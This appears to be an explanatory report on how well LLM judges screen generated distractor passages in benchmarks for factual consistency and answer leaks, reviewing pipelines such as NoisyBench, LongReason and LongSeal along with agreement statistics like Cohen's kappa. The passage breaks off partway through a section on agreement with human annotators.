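# How reliable are LLM judges at checking generated distractor passages for factual consistency and answer disclosure?

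## What is the judge asked to check, and what counts as a fault?

A distractor passage is text placed beside a test question to make it harder without changing or revealing the correct answer. Researchers use such passages in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers for comparing large language models (LLMs). Benchmark builders can write distractors by hand or find them with a search engine, but many now have one LLM (the generator) write them and then ask an LLM (the judge) which ones are fit to use. The judge typically sees the question, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct (the gold answer) and the candidate passage. It must decide whether the passage is factually consistent and keeps the answer hidden.

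The checks for factual consistency and answer disclosure both guard against misleading scores. A passage that gives the answer away makes a hard question easy, and a passage that changes the answer causes correct responses to be marked wrong. The scores alone don't reveal either fault. For example, a high score could come from leaked answers or from a capable model.

### Why benchmarks contain distractor passages

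Language models in use often read text from a search engine or another tool, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Some of that text only looks useful. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a retrieval company, distinguishes distractors, which are on topic but do not quite answer the question, from irrelevant content, which is unrelated to it. One question in the report is about the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate. The distractors, which Chroma's researchers wrote by hand, include the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the classmate. Adding one distractor lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further.

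Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked sixteen question-answering systems the same questions. The systems' average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75% to 36%. Much newer models also become less accurate when distractors are added. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered 70.8% of 144 questions about fast-changing facts from the supporting documents alone, 55.6% with a mixture of natural distractors added, and 34.0% with the harsher of two adversarial sets.

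Distractor passages can lower a model's accuracy even when they make up a small share of the text. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled a context of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) with a supporting passage and meaningless filler, then replaced some of the filler with Wikipedia passages that were on topic but unhelpful. When they replaced a tenth of the filler, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, dropped from 70.0% to 47.5%. When they replaced all of it, accuracy was 48.0%. If a small share of the text can affect accuracy that much, the quality of individual passages matters.

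Researchers call a passage that resembles a relevant one but does not answer the question a hard negative, whether a search engine found it or a model wrote it. Finding one is cheap when the document collection is large. But Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, point out that on a niche topic, or in a small collection, there may be only one document on the subject and so nothing to retrieve. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four kinds:

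- a passage on a closely related topic (for a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth, the birth date of Lincoln's son);
- a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different;
- a wrong answer that the passage denies;
- a wrong answer that the passage offers only as a possibility.

Generating passages also lets the builder control what they contain. The prompt in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) requires sentences that share a problem's vocabulary but are about a different person, time or place. The sentences must use invented names, contain no numbers and not restate the evidence.

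Instructions like these do not guarantee compliance, so the passages have to be checked. One common design gives the generator the gold answer and tells it not to mention or imply it. *NOVA* (2026) does this to produce noisy passages for its work on how confident models should be. A model that has to avoid stating a fact it has been given may well hint at it.

In small benchmarks, people check the distractors. Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers screen each candidate sentence. People also wrote and checked by hand the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests research agents by planting a document that contradicts the truth. For *MemToC* (2026), two annotators checked 575 records for leaked answers, unsuitable distractors and other defects. They passed 503, repaired the distractor in 39 and removed 33, so one record in eight had to be repaired or removed. The distractors in *MemToC* were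 short alternative answers, which are much quicker to read than passages.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,766 pairs, each made up of a question and a generated or existing hard negative. Most of the distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 English words. If every passage were that long, one person would take about 1,660 hours to read the set once at 250 words a minute. A language model can read it in a day for much less than that person's wages.

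A simpler check still would be to search the text and discard any passage that contains the gold answer, but this errs in both directions. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested it on 115 labelled cases for a closely related judgement, whether a retrieved text held enough information to answer a question. About one in eight of the texts that contained the answer string were not sufficient (precision 0.870), and the search missed about a quarter of the texts that were (recall 0.758). Spelling differences alone cause many misses. Gao and colleagues found that string matching wrongly failed 36 of 200 responses on HotpotQA, for reasons such as "3" in place of "three". Those were models' answers, not passages, but the wording of a passage can vary in the same ways. Amiraz and colleagues therefore supplemented the string search with a model trained to recognise when one text implies another. Using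 a general-purpose judge takes this approach further.

### What "factually consistent" can mean

In an invented benchmark item, the question is "In which city was the engineer Mara Velin born?", the gold answer is Trieste, and a document supplied with the question supports that answer. The benchmark's builder wants to add a distractor passage and tells the judge to make sure it is "factually consistent". The judge could take this to mean that the passage leaves the question and its gold answer intact, that it is true of the world, or that it does not contradict itself. A passage can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

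Suppose the generator writes, "Velin's first bridge crossed the Danube at Madrid." This is false about the real world, since the Danube doesn't run anywhere near Madrid. But the sentence is still acceptable as a distractor, because it doesn't change the facts the item depends on. Velin is still an engineer, and her only birthplace is still Trieste.

An accurate passage can still make a question unusable. Suppose the question asks where the engineer Mara Velin was born, and a passage correctly reports that two engineers of that name worked in Italy after the war, one from Trieste and one from Gorizia. The question would no longer have a single answer. Self-contradiction is a different problem. A passage in which Velin opens her office in 1949 and, two lines later, in 1952 is sloppy, but a reader looking for her birthplace can ignore the error.

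Jia and Liang relied on this difference between truth and harmlessness. One of their questions asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. They added a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore number 37 in the fictional "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The sentence is still acceptable because neither of their definitions requires it to be true. They call an added sentence compatible when it does not contradict the correct answer, and an altered example valid when a human reader would still give the listed answer.

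That is the sensible requirement for a distractor, and from here on "factual consistency" means this, except where a source clearly uses the term for truth about the world. A judge that enforced real-world truth would reject the Danube sentence and much else that a generator produces on purpose, including every invented name required by the prompt in *Are Tools All We Need?*.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "distractor", which also refers to the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. If the Velin question offered Trieste, Udine, Gorizia and Pola, the last three would be distractors. Such an option is a candidate answer, so it has to be wrong, and preferably provably wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which builds multiple-choice questions from scientific papers, keeps a wrong option only if specific evidence in the paper contradicts it. It does not accept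 an option just because the paper never mentions it, since an unmentioned claim may still be true. In *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark in epidemiology, the wrong options should be accurate facts from the source passage that answer a different question. The checking model assesses each option's role relative to the question and does not check its accuracy against outside knowledge.

Most of these tests make no sense for a passage, because a passage is not a candidate answer. Nobody can say whether 9,000 words about bridge-building are "the same type of thing" as Trieste. "Udine" is an ideal wrong option, but a passage stating that Velin was born in Udine is a serious problem. Still, the two senses of "distractor" get mixed up in practice. The prompts that Lee and colleagues used to screen their long passages describe the item being judged as an "incorrect option".

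### How a passage can give the answer away

The judge also has to check whether the passage discloses the answer. Disclosure is direct if the passage states the gold answer as the answer to the question, word for word or in paraphrase. It is indirect if the passage never does this but a reader can still work out the answer. The table shows examples of disclosure that a generator might produce for the Velin question, along with two texts that disclose nothing.

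| Text of the passage | What it does | Contains "Trieste"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Mara Velin was born in Trieste in 1921." | Direct disclosure, word for word | Yes |
| "Velin was a native of Triest, as the Austrians spelled it." | Direct disclosure, in paraphrase | No |
| "Velin's mother spent the whole of 1921 in Trieste. Mara arrived that June." | Indirect, by inference within the passage | Yes |
| "Velin was born in the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia." | Indirect, by outside knowledge | No |
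| "Velin was born in Trieste, Gorizia or Pola. It was not Gorizia, and she first saw Pola at nineteen." | Indirect, by elimination | Yes |
| "Velin was born in the same city as the painter Livia Sorn." In another passage: "Livia Sorn was born in Trieste." | Indirect, by combining two passages | Only the second |
| "In 1954 Velin inspected the cranes in the port of Trieste." | Harmless mention of the city | Yes |
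| "Mara Velin was born in Udine." | States a wrong answer | No |

A search for "Trieste" would reject the harmless sentence about cranes but miss the Austrian spelling and the reference to the regional capital, both of which reveal the answer to anyone who knows a little geography.

The Livia Sorn pair poses a different problem. Neither passage gives away the answer by itself, so a judge that reads candidates one at a time would find no fault. Generating several distractors for one question routinely carries this risk, and the prompt in *NOVA* asks for five at once. *DRNOISE* deliberately spreads answers across documents. One of its tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. A vendor directory, a list of certificate expiry dates and the shipment records together identify one company, though no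 document names it as the answer. Combining this evidence is the intended way to solve the task, but the same arrangement in a set of distractors would be a leak.

How much a leak matters depends on what else the model is given. If a supporting document already states that Velin was born in Trieste, a distractor that repeats this confirms the fact and gives the model a second chance to find it. But when the question comes without supporting documents, as a math problem does, the distractor reveals something the model was supposed to work out itself.

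### Cases on which careful readers differ

Annotators would agree about the first line of the table but not about the passage on the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia. One will say that the passage does not contain the answer, because the reader has to supply it from their own knowledge of geography. Another will say that the passage effectively discloses the answer, because every model worth testing knows the capital.

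Published rules differ in the same way. Gao and colleagues, who filtered retrieved passages with GPT-4o mini, say they aim to remove those that contain the answer in any form, but their prompt is narrower. The judge may allow for synonyms and paraphrases but must count only what the documents explicitly state, without outside knowledge or assumptions. The passage that mentions the regional capital passes under that instruction. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark on when models should decline to answer, a separate verifier checks that the scenario leading up to a question does not "state or directly imply" the target fact. It is unclear whether an inference that relies on knowing geography counts as direct. The generator's instructions in *NOVA* exclude any information that could imply the answer, so the passage clearly fails under them.

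The narrow rule is hard to defend by arguing that models cannot make the connection, because other benchmarks depend on their making it. *NOLIMA* (2025) tests whether models can find a clue that shares almost no words with the question. In an example that Chroma reproduces, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the clue is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma found that 72.4% of the benchmark's question-and-clue pairs need outside knowledge of this sort. Another team's filter would let a passage with this kind of link through, on the ground that it doesn't contain the answer. For a distractor, the wider rule looks right, because what matters is whether the model under test can infer Trieste from the passage.

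The wider rule also has unclear cases. A passage that rules out Gorizia but leaves a dozen cities possible narrows the field without disclosing anything, while one that leaves two cities gives a guesser even odds. A builder has to draw a line somewhere, and two annotators can at least apply "the passage leaves only one possible answer" in the same way. The crane inspection passage raises a smaller version of this problem. It doesn't mention Velin's birth, but if Trieste is the only city in it, a model with no better guess may pick Trieste. The instructions in *NOVA* prevent this by forbidding any mention of the gold answer, but that also bans a good kind of distractor.

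Jia and Liang's definition excludes the Udine sentence because it contradicts the correct answer. *NOVA* also excludes it, because its passages must not lead to any alternative answer either. *DRNOISE*, by contrast, is designed around adding one ordinary-looking document that asserts a false answer. Four models that did well without that document lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy when it was added. *DRNOISE* considers this fair because the other records still determine a unique answer and refute the false one, provided that the records and the added document concern the same entities, period and conditions.

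That proviso seems the right test. If the Velin item includes a birth register that a careful reader would trust over a stray remark, the Udine passage makes the question harder, but Trieste is still the correct answer. If the item includes no evidence, a model that answers "Udine" has read its material correctly, but the benchmark will mark it wrong. The same test works for hedged wording ("Velin may have been born in Udine"), which falls between these two cases.

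Some disputes arise from a flaw in the question or the gold answer, not in the passage. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes a spot check of training data for search systems, in which GPT-4o had flagged supposed negatives as real answers. Some of the flags were GPT-4o's mistakes. In other cases the query, such as one about the meaning of yin and yang, was so vague that nearly any passage answered it. In a few, the gold answer was wrong. For a question about when a professional ice hockey organisation began, the gold passage gave 1997 and the supposed negative gave the correct year, 1917. Similarly, if Velin had in fact been born in Udine, a judge that relied on the gold answer would reject the only accurate passage in the set. Annotators need a way to mark such items as defective instead of having to give a verdict on the distractor.

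People can disagree on judgements like these even when they have written instructions. In *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024), three raters with instructions judged whether each of 500 retrieved texts was relevant to a question, and all three agreed on 351 (70%). Relevance is a looser notion than disclosure, so this figure does not apply directly to disclosure. But if human labels for distractors contain even part of that disagreement, a researcher who compares a judge with those labels will count disagreements about the rule as the judge's errors. The researcher therefore has to write the rule before making the comparison, and include decisions on the regional capital, the Sorn pair and Udine.

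### The four outcomes of a check

Once the rule is fixed, every candidate passage is either faulty (it discloses the answer or breaks factual consistency) or sound, and the judge either rejects or accepts it. Here is an invented run with 1,000 candidates, 100 of them faulty:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages (100) | 80 faults caught | 20 faults missed |
| Sound passages (900) | 45 sound passages rejected | 855 sound passages kept |

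Sensitivity is the share of faulty passages that the judge rejects, here 80/100 = 80%. Specificity is the share of sound passages that it accepts, here 855/900 = 95%. The base rate is the share of faulty passages among all candidates before any filtering, here 100/1,000 = 10%. It is easy to confuse the base rate with the share of candidates that the judge rejects, which is 12.5% in this run because the judge rejects 80 faulty passages and 45 sound ones.

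If the judge rejects a sound passage, the builder can usually generate another, but if it misses a fault, the fault goes into the benchmark. Wrong rejections still matter because an overly strict judge is most likely to reject the passages closest to the question, and repeatedly removing those makes the test easier.

Overall agreement percentages hide most of this. The judge in the table judges 935 of 1,000 passages correctly, while one that accepted every passage unread would be correct on 900. A filter that catches four faults in five therefore scores only 3.5 points higher than one that catches none, and the gap shrinks further when faults are rarer. Readers also need to check which result a source counts as a "positive". If it is the presence of the answer, recall is sensitivity to disclosure, and the 0.758 for string search in *Sufficient Context* means missing about a quarter of the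 leaks. If a positive is a passage fit for use, recall is specificity.

The base rate, sensitivity and specificity all depend on the rule for what counts as a fault. Suppose the 20 missed faults in the table are all of the Friuli-Venezia Giulia kind, and the builder decides to count only what a passage explicitly states. Those 20 passages are now sound. Although the judge's decisions are the same, the base rate falls from 10% to 8%, sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%, and specificity barely changes, from 95.0% to 95.1%.

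## How do published benchmarks carry out the check?

The wording of the judge's prompt determines what counts as a fault. A paper may summarise the criteria in one sentence and print the full prompt in an appendix, but the two don't always match.

### Two checks in sequence

NoisyBench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built for *Lost in the Noise*, is a good case to follow closely because its appendix contains both the procedure and the prompts. It adds distractors to eleven existing datasets. Three of them test question answering over retrieved documents and already come with hard negatives, so the researchers reused those. The other eight cover mathematics, science, logic, social bias, models' self-awareness and survival instinct, and customer-service tasks. For these, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives, in three steps:

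1. Gemini writes a long passage that resembles the question in topic and style but has no bearing on the answer.
2. Gemini receives the question, the gold answer and the passage, and decides whether the passage leaves the question as it was. If not, the researchers discard the item.
3. If the item survives, Gemini decides whether the passage includes or implies the gold answer. If it does, the researchers discard the item.

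The filter removed 2.7% of the samples, about 77, and left 2,766. Lee and colleagues do not say how many failed the consistency check and how many failed the disclosure check, so it is unclear how many leaks Gemini found. The 2.7% is a share of the full dataset, which includes retrieval questions with reused hard negatives, so the rate among newly generated passages may be higher. Either a careful generator or a lenient judge would produce a low rejection rate.

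The paper is inconsistent about whether Gemini received the gold answer when it wrote the passages. According to the appendix, it received both the question and the answer, but the printed template has a slot only for the question. If the prompt included the answer, the main risk is that the passages hint at it. With only the question, Gemini had to solve each problem to determine what to leave out. It would then have avoided the wrong number on some problems in AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% with no distractors present.

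Gemini was also judging passages it had written itself. Lee and colleagues describe the filter as "multi-turn prompting", which suggests that the disclosure check followed the consistency check in the same conversation. If so, Gemini's context still included its earlier approval of the passage when it checked for answer disclosure.

The paper reports no human validation of the Gemini filter, either for the passages it accepted or for those it rejected.

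The same gap affects a simpler check in the paper. In other test conditions, each question comes with 100 random documents or 20 random chat histories. The researchers used a language model and a set of rules to look for relevant information in these, and found none. The documents alone accounted for more than 276,000 pairings with a question. Finding nothing in them is a little surprising, since the random documents and one of the question sets, MuSiQue, both draw on Wikipedia. Reading a sample by hand would have helped to show whether the documents contained no relevant information or the check missed it.

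### Prompts written for a different kind of distractor

The "incorrect option" wording in NoisyBench's prompts also affects their criteria. The table shows how these criteria apply to the Velin item, whose gold answer is Trieste.

| Check | Criterion in the prompt | Applied to the wrong option "Udine" | Applied to a long passage about Velin's bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same type of thing as the gold answer | Passes, since both are cities | Fails if taken literally, since a passage is not a city |
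| Consistency | Makes sense in the context of the question | Passes | Hard to say what would count |
| Consistency | Leaves the question's premise intact | Passes | Fits the purpose |
| Disclosure | Not a paraphrase, synonym or subset of the gold answer | Passes | Passes if applied to the passage as a whole, even when one sentence gives the birthplace |
| Disclosure | Factually false, and not a valid alternative answer | Passes | Fails if taken literally and the passage is accurate |
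| Disclosure | Does not imply the gold answer | Passes | Fits the purpose |

Taken literally, the criterion about type would have excluded all generated passages, but the finished benchmark includes them, so Gemini must have ignored this criterion or read it loosely. That was sensible, but its verdicts alone don't show what rule it applied instead. The prompts also require a short explanation with each verdict, which would help, but the paper doesn't reproduce any.

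The disclosure prompt is better than its criteria suggest. Its task description explicitly forbids distractors that include or imply the correct answer, and a strong model will probably follow that instruction regardless of the criteria listed below it. A passage stating that Velin was born in Trieste would very likely fail. The prompt gives much less guidance on indirect disclosure. Its only example of an implied answer is a distractor that names a broader category, and it does not mention elimination, outside knowledge or a calculation the reader could complete.

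In the main text, Lee and colleagues say the filter is meant more broadly to ensure that no distractor helps solve the problem, but neither prompt covers this. For example, a passage for a competition problem could explain the one theorem that solves it without mentioning the final number.

The researchers' own training data shows how easily a model can write a passage that helps with a question without stating its answer. The data includes generated hints meant to do this. One printed hint, for a problem about two lines tangent to a parabola, works through most of the algebra without giving the total. To screen the hints, the researchers prompted a model to judge whether each document contained enough information to deduce the gold answer. Applying the same test to the distractors and rejecting every "yes" would have been a better leak check than the one they used.

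### What the printed examples show

Some of the paper's examples allow a small independent check. One comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes whose correct answer is often that the text doesn't say. In this example, two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The gold answer is "Not enough info". The tested model chose Noor when a hard negative was added, and Lee and colleagues present this as a failure caused by the distractor.

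The paper omits the distractor but prints the model's reasoning, which describes it. In one narrative, Noor listens to her husband Omar at home and accepts his view, while Miguel and his wife decide things together. If that description is accurate, the passage supplied some of the information that was supposed to be missing. The answer "Noor" is still poorly supported, since another narrative apparently has Noor deciding jointly. But the passage at least weakened the gold answer, and it passed Gemini's consistency check.

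A distractor can change the correct answer unusually easily when that answer is "not enough information", because any added story about the same people may supply what was missing. Adding hard negatives lowered accuracy on BBQ from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that loss may come from passages that changed the correct answer, but someone would have to read them to find out how much.

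In another example, a text labeled "hard negative distractor" answers the question, which is who holds the record for the most wins in the Grammys' Album of the Year category. The text opens with forum comments about Taylor Swift and later says that Serban Ghenea, an engineer and mixer, is the most frequent winner, with five awards. That is correct, according to Guinness World Records' *Most Album of the Year awards won at the Grammys (female)*.

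The question appears to come from one of the retrieval datasets, where a document supporting the answer is included among the hard negatives. The printed text may include that document, in which case this isn't a leak, but a reader can't tell from the paper.

Other examples look sound. For a flight-booking task, the generated passage contains rambling remarks about frequent-flyer status, a promotional email and carbon offsets, without changing the customer's requirements.

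### Redrafting until the judge accepts

NoisyBench discards an item that fails the check. Another common design is to have the generator try again. *LongReason* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design to turn short multiple-choice reasoning questions into 794 long ones. The passages it checked contain the evidence needed for the answer, so they are not distractors, but the check is closely related because the new text must not change the answer.

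In one of their items, Alice scored no higher than Bob, Bob no higher than Charlie, Charlie no higher than Eve, and David no lower than Eve. The question is who scored highest among Alice, Bob, Charlie and David, and the answer is David. GPT-4o first splits such an item into a background text and a question that clearly refers to it. It then expands the background into separate paragraphs, ideally with each key fact in its own paragraph. The researchers scatter these paragraphs among unrelated passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, after a model has rewritten the passages to match the paragraphs' style. The main text lists the model as GPT-4, but the appendix lists it as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

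Like a distractor, an expanded paragraph could give the answer away by mentioning that David came top of the class, or change the answer by mentioning that Charlie did.

GPT-4o checks its own work at both stages. When it splits the item, it is prompted to write the background, the question and an analysis of them, and then in the same reply to answer yes or no on whether the result still means the same as the original.

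After the expansion, a separate prompt shows GPT-4o the original background, the question and the expanded text, but not the gold answer. GPT-4o must then answer yes or no to three questions:

- Does the expanded text contain all the key information from the original?
- Does it contain information that will affect the answer?
- Do all its paragraphs relate to the question's main topic or character?

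A sound text should presumably get yes, no and yes. But the question about affecting the answer is badly worded, because the expanded text has to contain the fact that Bob did not beat Charlie, and that fact affects the answer. A judge that read the question literally would answer "yes" for every sound text. GPT-4o probably took it to be about added information, as most people would, but here too we are partly guessing which rule it applied.

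GPT-4o could write up to five drafts of each item, and Ling and colleagues kept only the drafts that passed. They report that 99.34% of items passed the splitting check within five drafts, and 94.67% passed the expansion check.

These percentages are a poor measure of how often the judge rejected a draft. If every draft has the same independent chance *p* of passing, the share of items that pass within five drafts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. This equals 94.67% when *p* is about 44%, so the judge could have rejected more than half of the individual expansions. For the splitting stage, *p* is about 63%. Items differ in difficulty, so the true average pass rate per draft is higher than these figures, but the paper does not report it.

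Redrafting also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If every draft of an item is faulty and the judge misses such faults 20% of the time, a faulty draft gets through 20% of the time with one draft, but 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time with up to five, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. A pipeline that redrafts therefore needs a stricter judge than one that discards an item when its first draft is rejected.

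Ling and colleagues describe no check of this kind for the rewritten passages from the Pile, which are the actual distractors in LongReason. The risk there is fairly low, since unrelated text seldom mentions the specific people in a question. The whole dataset cost under $200, which shows the appeal of automating everything.

### Why a sample of wrong answers cannot reveal leaks

Ling and colleagues did look at some items by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90.42% of the short questions correctly, 84.11% of the expanded ones and 77.81% of those with 8,000 tokens of context. The researchers wanted to know whether faulty text had caused these drops. They examined 20 questions that the model had answered correctly in the short form and incorrectly after expansion, and found that the expansion had introduced ambiguity or errors in three. They then examined 20 failures from the step that added irrelevant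 passages, and found that the added text had affected two. (The paper describes these 20 as right in the longer version and wrong in the shorter one, but its argument only makes sense the other way round.)

This supports the claim that most of the errors were the model's own, but it is a weak measure of quality, partly because the samples are small. Three faults in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38% for the true fault rate.

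A larger sample of the same kind would still miss every leak that led the model to the right answer, because the sample includes only items whose expanded question the model got wrong. It can catch faults that change the answer, since those make the model fail. But suppose an expanded paragraph reveals that David came top. If Gemini 1.5 Pro answers both the short and expanded questions correctly, nobody inspects the item. If it gets the short question wrong and the expanded one right because of the leak, the item is still left out.

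To find leaks, a researcher has to read items that models got right, ideally starting with questions that a model answered incorrectly before the new text was added and correctly afterwards. LongReason's published scores suggest that this would have been worth doing. Of the 21 models tested, four did better on the expanded questions than on the originals, and Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 50.32% to 64.94%. The reason may be harmless. For example, the scoring uses the letter that follows the words "the answer is", and a model could have broken that format more often on the short questions. But some of the expanded paragraphs could also have spelled out a step the model was supposed to work out. Ling and colleagues do not examine these increases.

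The failure cases that Lee and colleagues publish have the same limitation. They can reveal a passage that weakened the gold answer, as the passage about Noor may have done, but not a passage that disclosed the answer to the model.

### Screening retrieved pages and altered passages

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to screen distractors that were retrieved rather than generated. LongSeal, the long-document part of the benchmark, pairs each of 254 difficult questions with one document that supports the answer and up to 50 hard negatives. The hard negatives came from Google searches, some restricted to pages from before 2023. GPT-4o mini then removed any that might let a reader infer the correct answer.

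This rule is broader than the one in NoisyBench's disclosure prompt because it covers every kind of inference. We don't know how well GPT-4o mini applied it, because Pham and colleagues do not report the filter's prompt, the number of pages it removed or any human check of its decisions. They do report that people agreed with GPT-4o mini on 98% of 100 cases, but those cases involved grading models' answers against a reference answer, so the figure doesn't show that the filter works.

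GPT-4o mini may not catch every distractor page that leads to the answer. Given only the supporting documents, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. If those models often fail to get from the right document to the answer, GPT-4o mini will sometimes miss that another page leads there too. It would miss fewer such pages if it were given the gold answer, because recognising a route to a known answer is easier than finding the answer. The paper does not say whether the gold answer was provided.

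For some of the questions, passages can also reveal the answer in combination. One question asks how many offices Google has opened across the Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Middle East since the start of 2022. The answer is 11, because the total was 23 then and 34 when the researchers wrote the question. A reader could work this out from one page with the old total and another with the new one, though each page would look harmless on its own.

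Pham and colleagues do not describe a consistency check for LongSeal. Such a check would have changed the benchmark, because they wanted it to include outdated and conflicting pages. They rely on the supporting document and a carefully worded question to keep the answer unique. NoisyBench draws on LongSeal and reuses its hard negatives, so it may also have inherited leaks that GPT-4o mini missed.

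*PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) generates distractors to train a model to resist them, rather than to test one. Its pipeline starts from the passage that contains the answer. A language model picks out the most important names, places and dates, makes the question more open-ended, and alters those details to create a passage in the same style. An evaluation prompt then scores the result from 1 to 5 for how relevant, confusing and well formatted it is. The process repeats until the score reaches 4, or stops after five rounds. The pipeline produced 2,589 training examples.

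This method replaces the answer to keep it out of the passage, which works only if the model replaces the right detail. If the answer is Trieste and the original text is "Velin was born in Trieste in 1921", changing the year to 1931 leaves the answer in the passage. A score for how confusing the passage is might catch this indirectly, since a passage that repeats the right answer isn't confusing.

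The more open-ended question is a bigger obstacle to using the method in a benchmark. Kachuee and colleagues want the original and altered passages each to offer a plausible answer. In a benchmark, that would break factual consistency unless something else in the item, such as the user's location or the date, determined which answer was correct.

Amiraz and colleagues filtered passages with a string search backed by a specially trained model, so their check does not depend on how a general-purpose judge interprets its prompt.

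### The pipelines side by side

The table compares the four pipelines that use a general-purpose model as the judge. The NoisyBench, LongReason and LongSeal papers provide no human labels for a random sample of accepted passages, so readers cannot work out how many faults the judge missed.

| | NoisyBench | LongReason | LongSeal | PrismRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lee and colleagues | Ling and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | Kachuee and colleagues |
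| Text under check | Distractors for testing | Expanded evidence, not distractors | Distractors for testing | Distractors for training |
| Who writes it | Gemini 2.5 Pro; existing hard negatives for retrieval tasks | GPT-4o | Nobody; Google searches find it | A language model, by altering the supporting passage |
| Who judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | A language model |
| What the judge sees | Question, gold answer, passage | Original text, question, expanded text; no gold answer at the expansion check | The retrieved page; other inputs not stated | The altered passage |
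| What the judge must decide | Does it preserve the question? Does it include or imply the answer? | Is the meaning the same? Is all key information there, with nothing that affects the answer, and all on topic? | Could a reader infer the answer? | How relevant, confusing and well formatted is it, from 1 to 5? |
| How much it rejects | 2.7% of samples | After up to five drafts, 0.7% of items at splitting and 5.3% at expansion | Not reported | Anything still below 4 after five rounds; 2,589 examples kept |
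| What people checked | No check of the filter reported | 40 questions that one model got wrong | No check of the filter reported; 100 graded answers for another task | The pipeline relies on automatic checks |

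## How well do the judges agree with human annotators?

To measure how many faults a judge misses, people have to label a sample of the same passages without knowing what the judge decided. NoisyBench, LongReason and LongSeal include no such comparison. Studies of similar judgements do, and their results range from modest to perfect agreement. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose their samples and measured agreement.

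### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of passages on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. As noted earlier, it says little when faults are rare. Take 1,000 passages, 40 of which leak the answer, and a judge that catches 10 of the leaks and wrongly flags 10 sound passages:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 10 | 30 | 40 |
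| Sound passages | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 960 of the 1,000 passages, so raw agreement is 96%. But it catches only 25% of the leaks (its sensitivity), and a judge that flagged nothing would also reach 96% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept handing out labels at the same rates without reading anything:

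κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, people label 4% of the passages as leaks and the judge flags 2%. By chance, both would label 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 of the passages as leaks and 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9408 as sound, so pₑ is 0.9416. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9416) / (1 − 0.9416), or about 0.32. For the judge that flags nothing, pₑ is 0.96, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0.

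Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real data. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna decided whether pairs of web searches were the same or different. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 97% of 102 pairs, but kappa was only 0.65, so one of the labels must have applied to roughly one pair in 20. Raw figures, such as the 93% accuracy of the rater in *Sufficient Context*, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

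When one label is rare, kappa can be low even if annotators agree on almost every item. In an experiment with *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing retrieval-augmented generation, two annotators disagreed on one of 30 statements, and kappa was 0. One of them had given every statement the same label, which makes kappa 0 even when the other annotator almost always agrees.

A bigger problem for our purpose is that kappa gives a missed leak and a false alarm the same weight. Suppose a stricter judge reads the same 1,000 passages, catches 32 of the 40 leaks and wrongly flags 105 sound passages. Its kappa is also about 0.32, and its raw agreement is lower, at 88.7%. A benchmark builder should still much prefer it, because it leaves 8 leaks in the benchmark instead of 30. Readers can see this difference only from the four counts in the table, and researchers seldom publish those counts.

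### Modest agreement on hard negatives

The closest sizeable comparisons use hard negatives that a search system retrieved, not generated distractors. Developers train search systems on these passages as examples of what not to return. Some of them do answer the query, and finding these "false negatives" is much like checking a distractor for answer disclosure.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used two LLM judges in sequence to check hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini read each query with its correct passage and up to 25 hard negatives, and GPT-4o rechecked the queries where GPT-4o-mini had flagged something. Three human assessors then labelled 670 pairs of a query and a hard negative without seeing the models' verdicts. Kappa with the human labels was 0.320 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.390 for GPT-4o.

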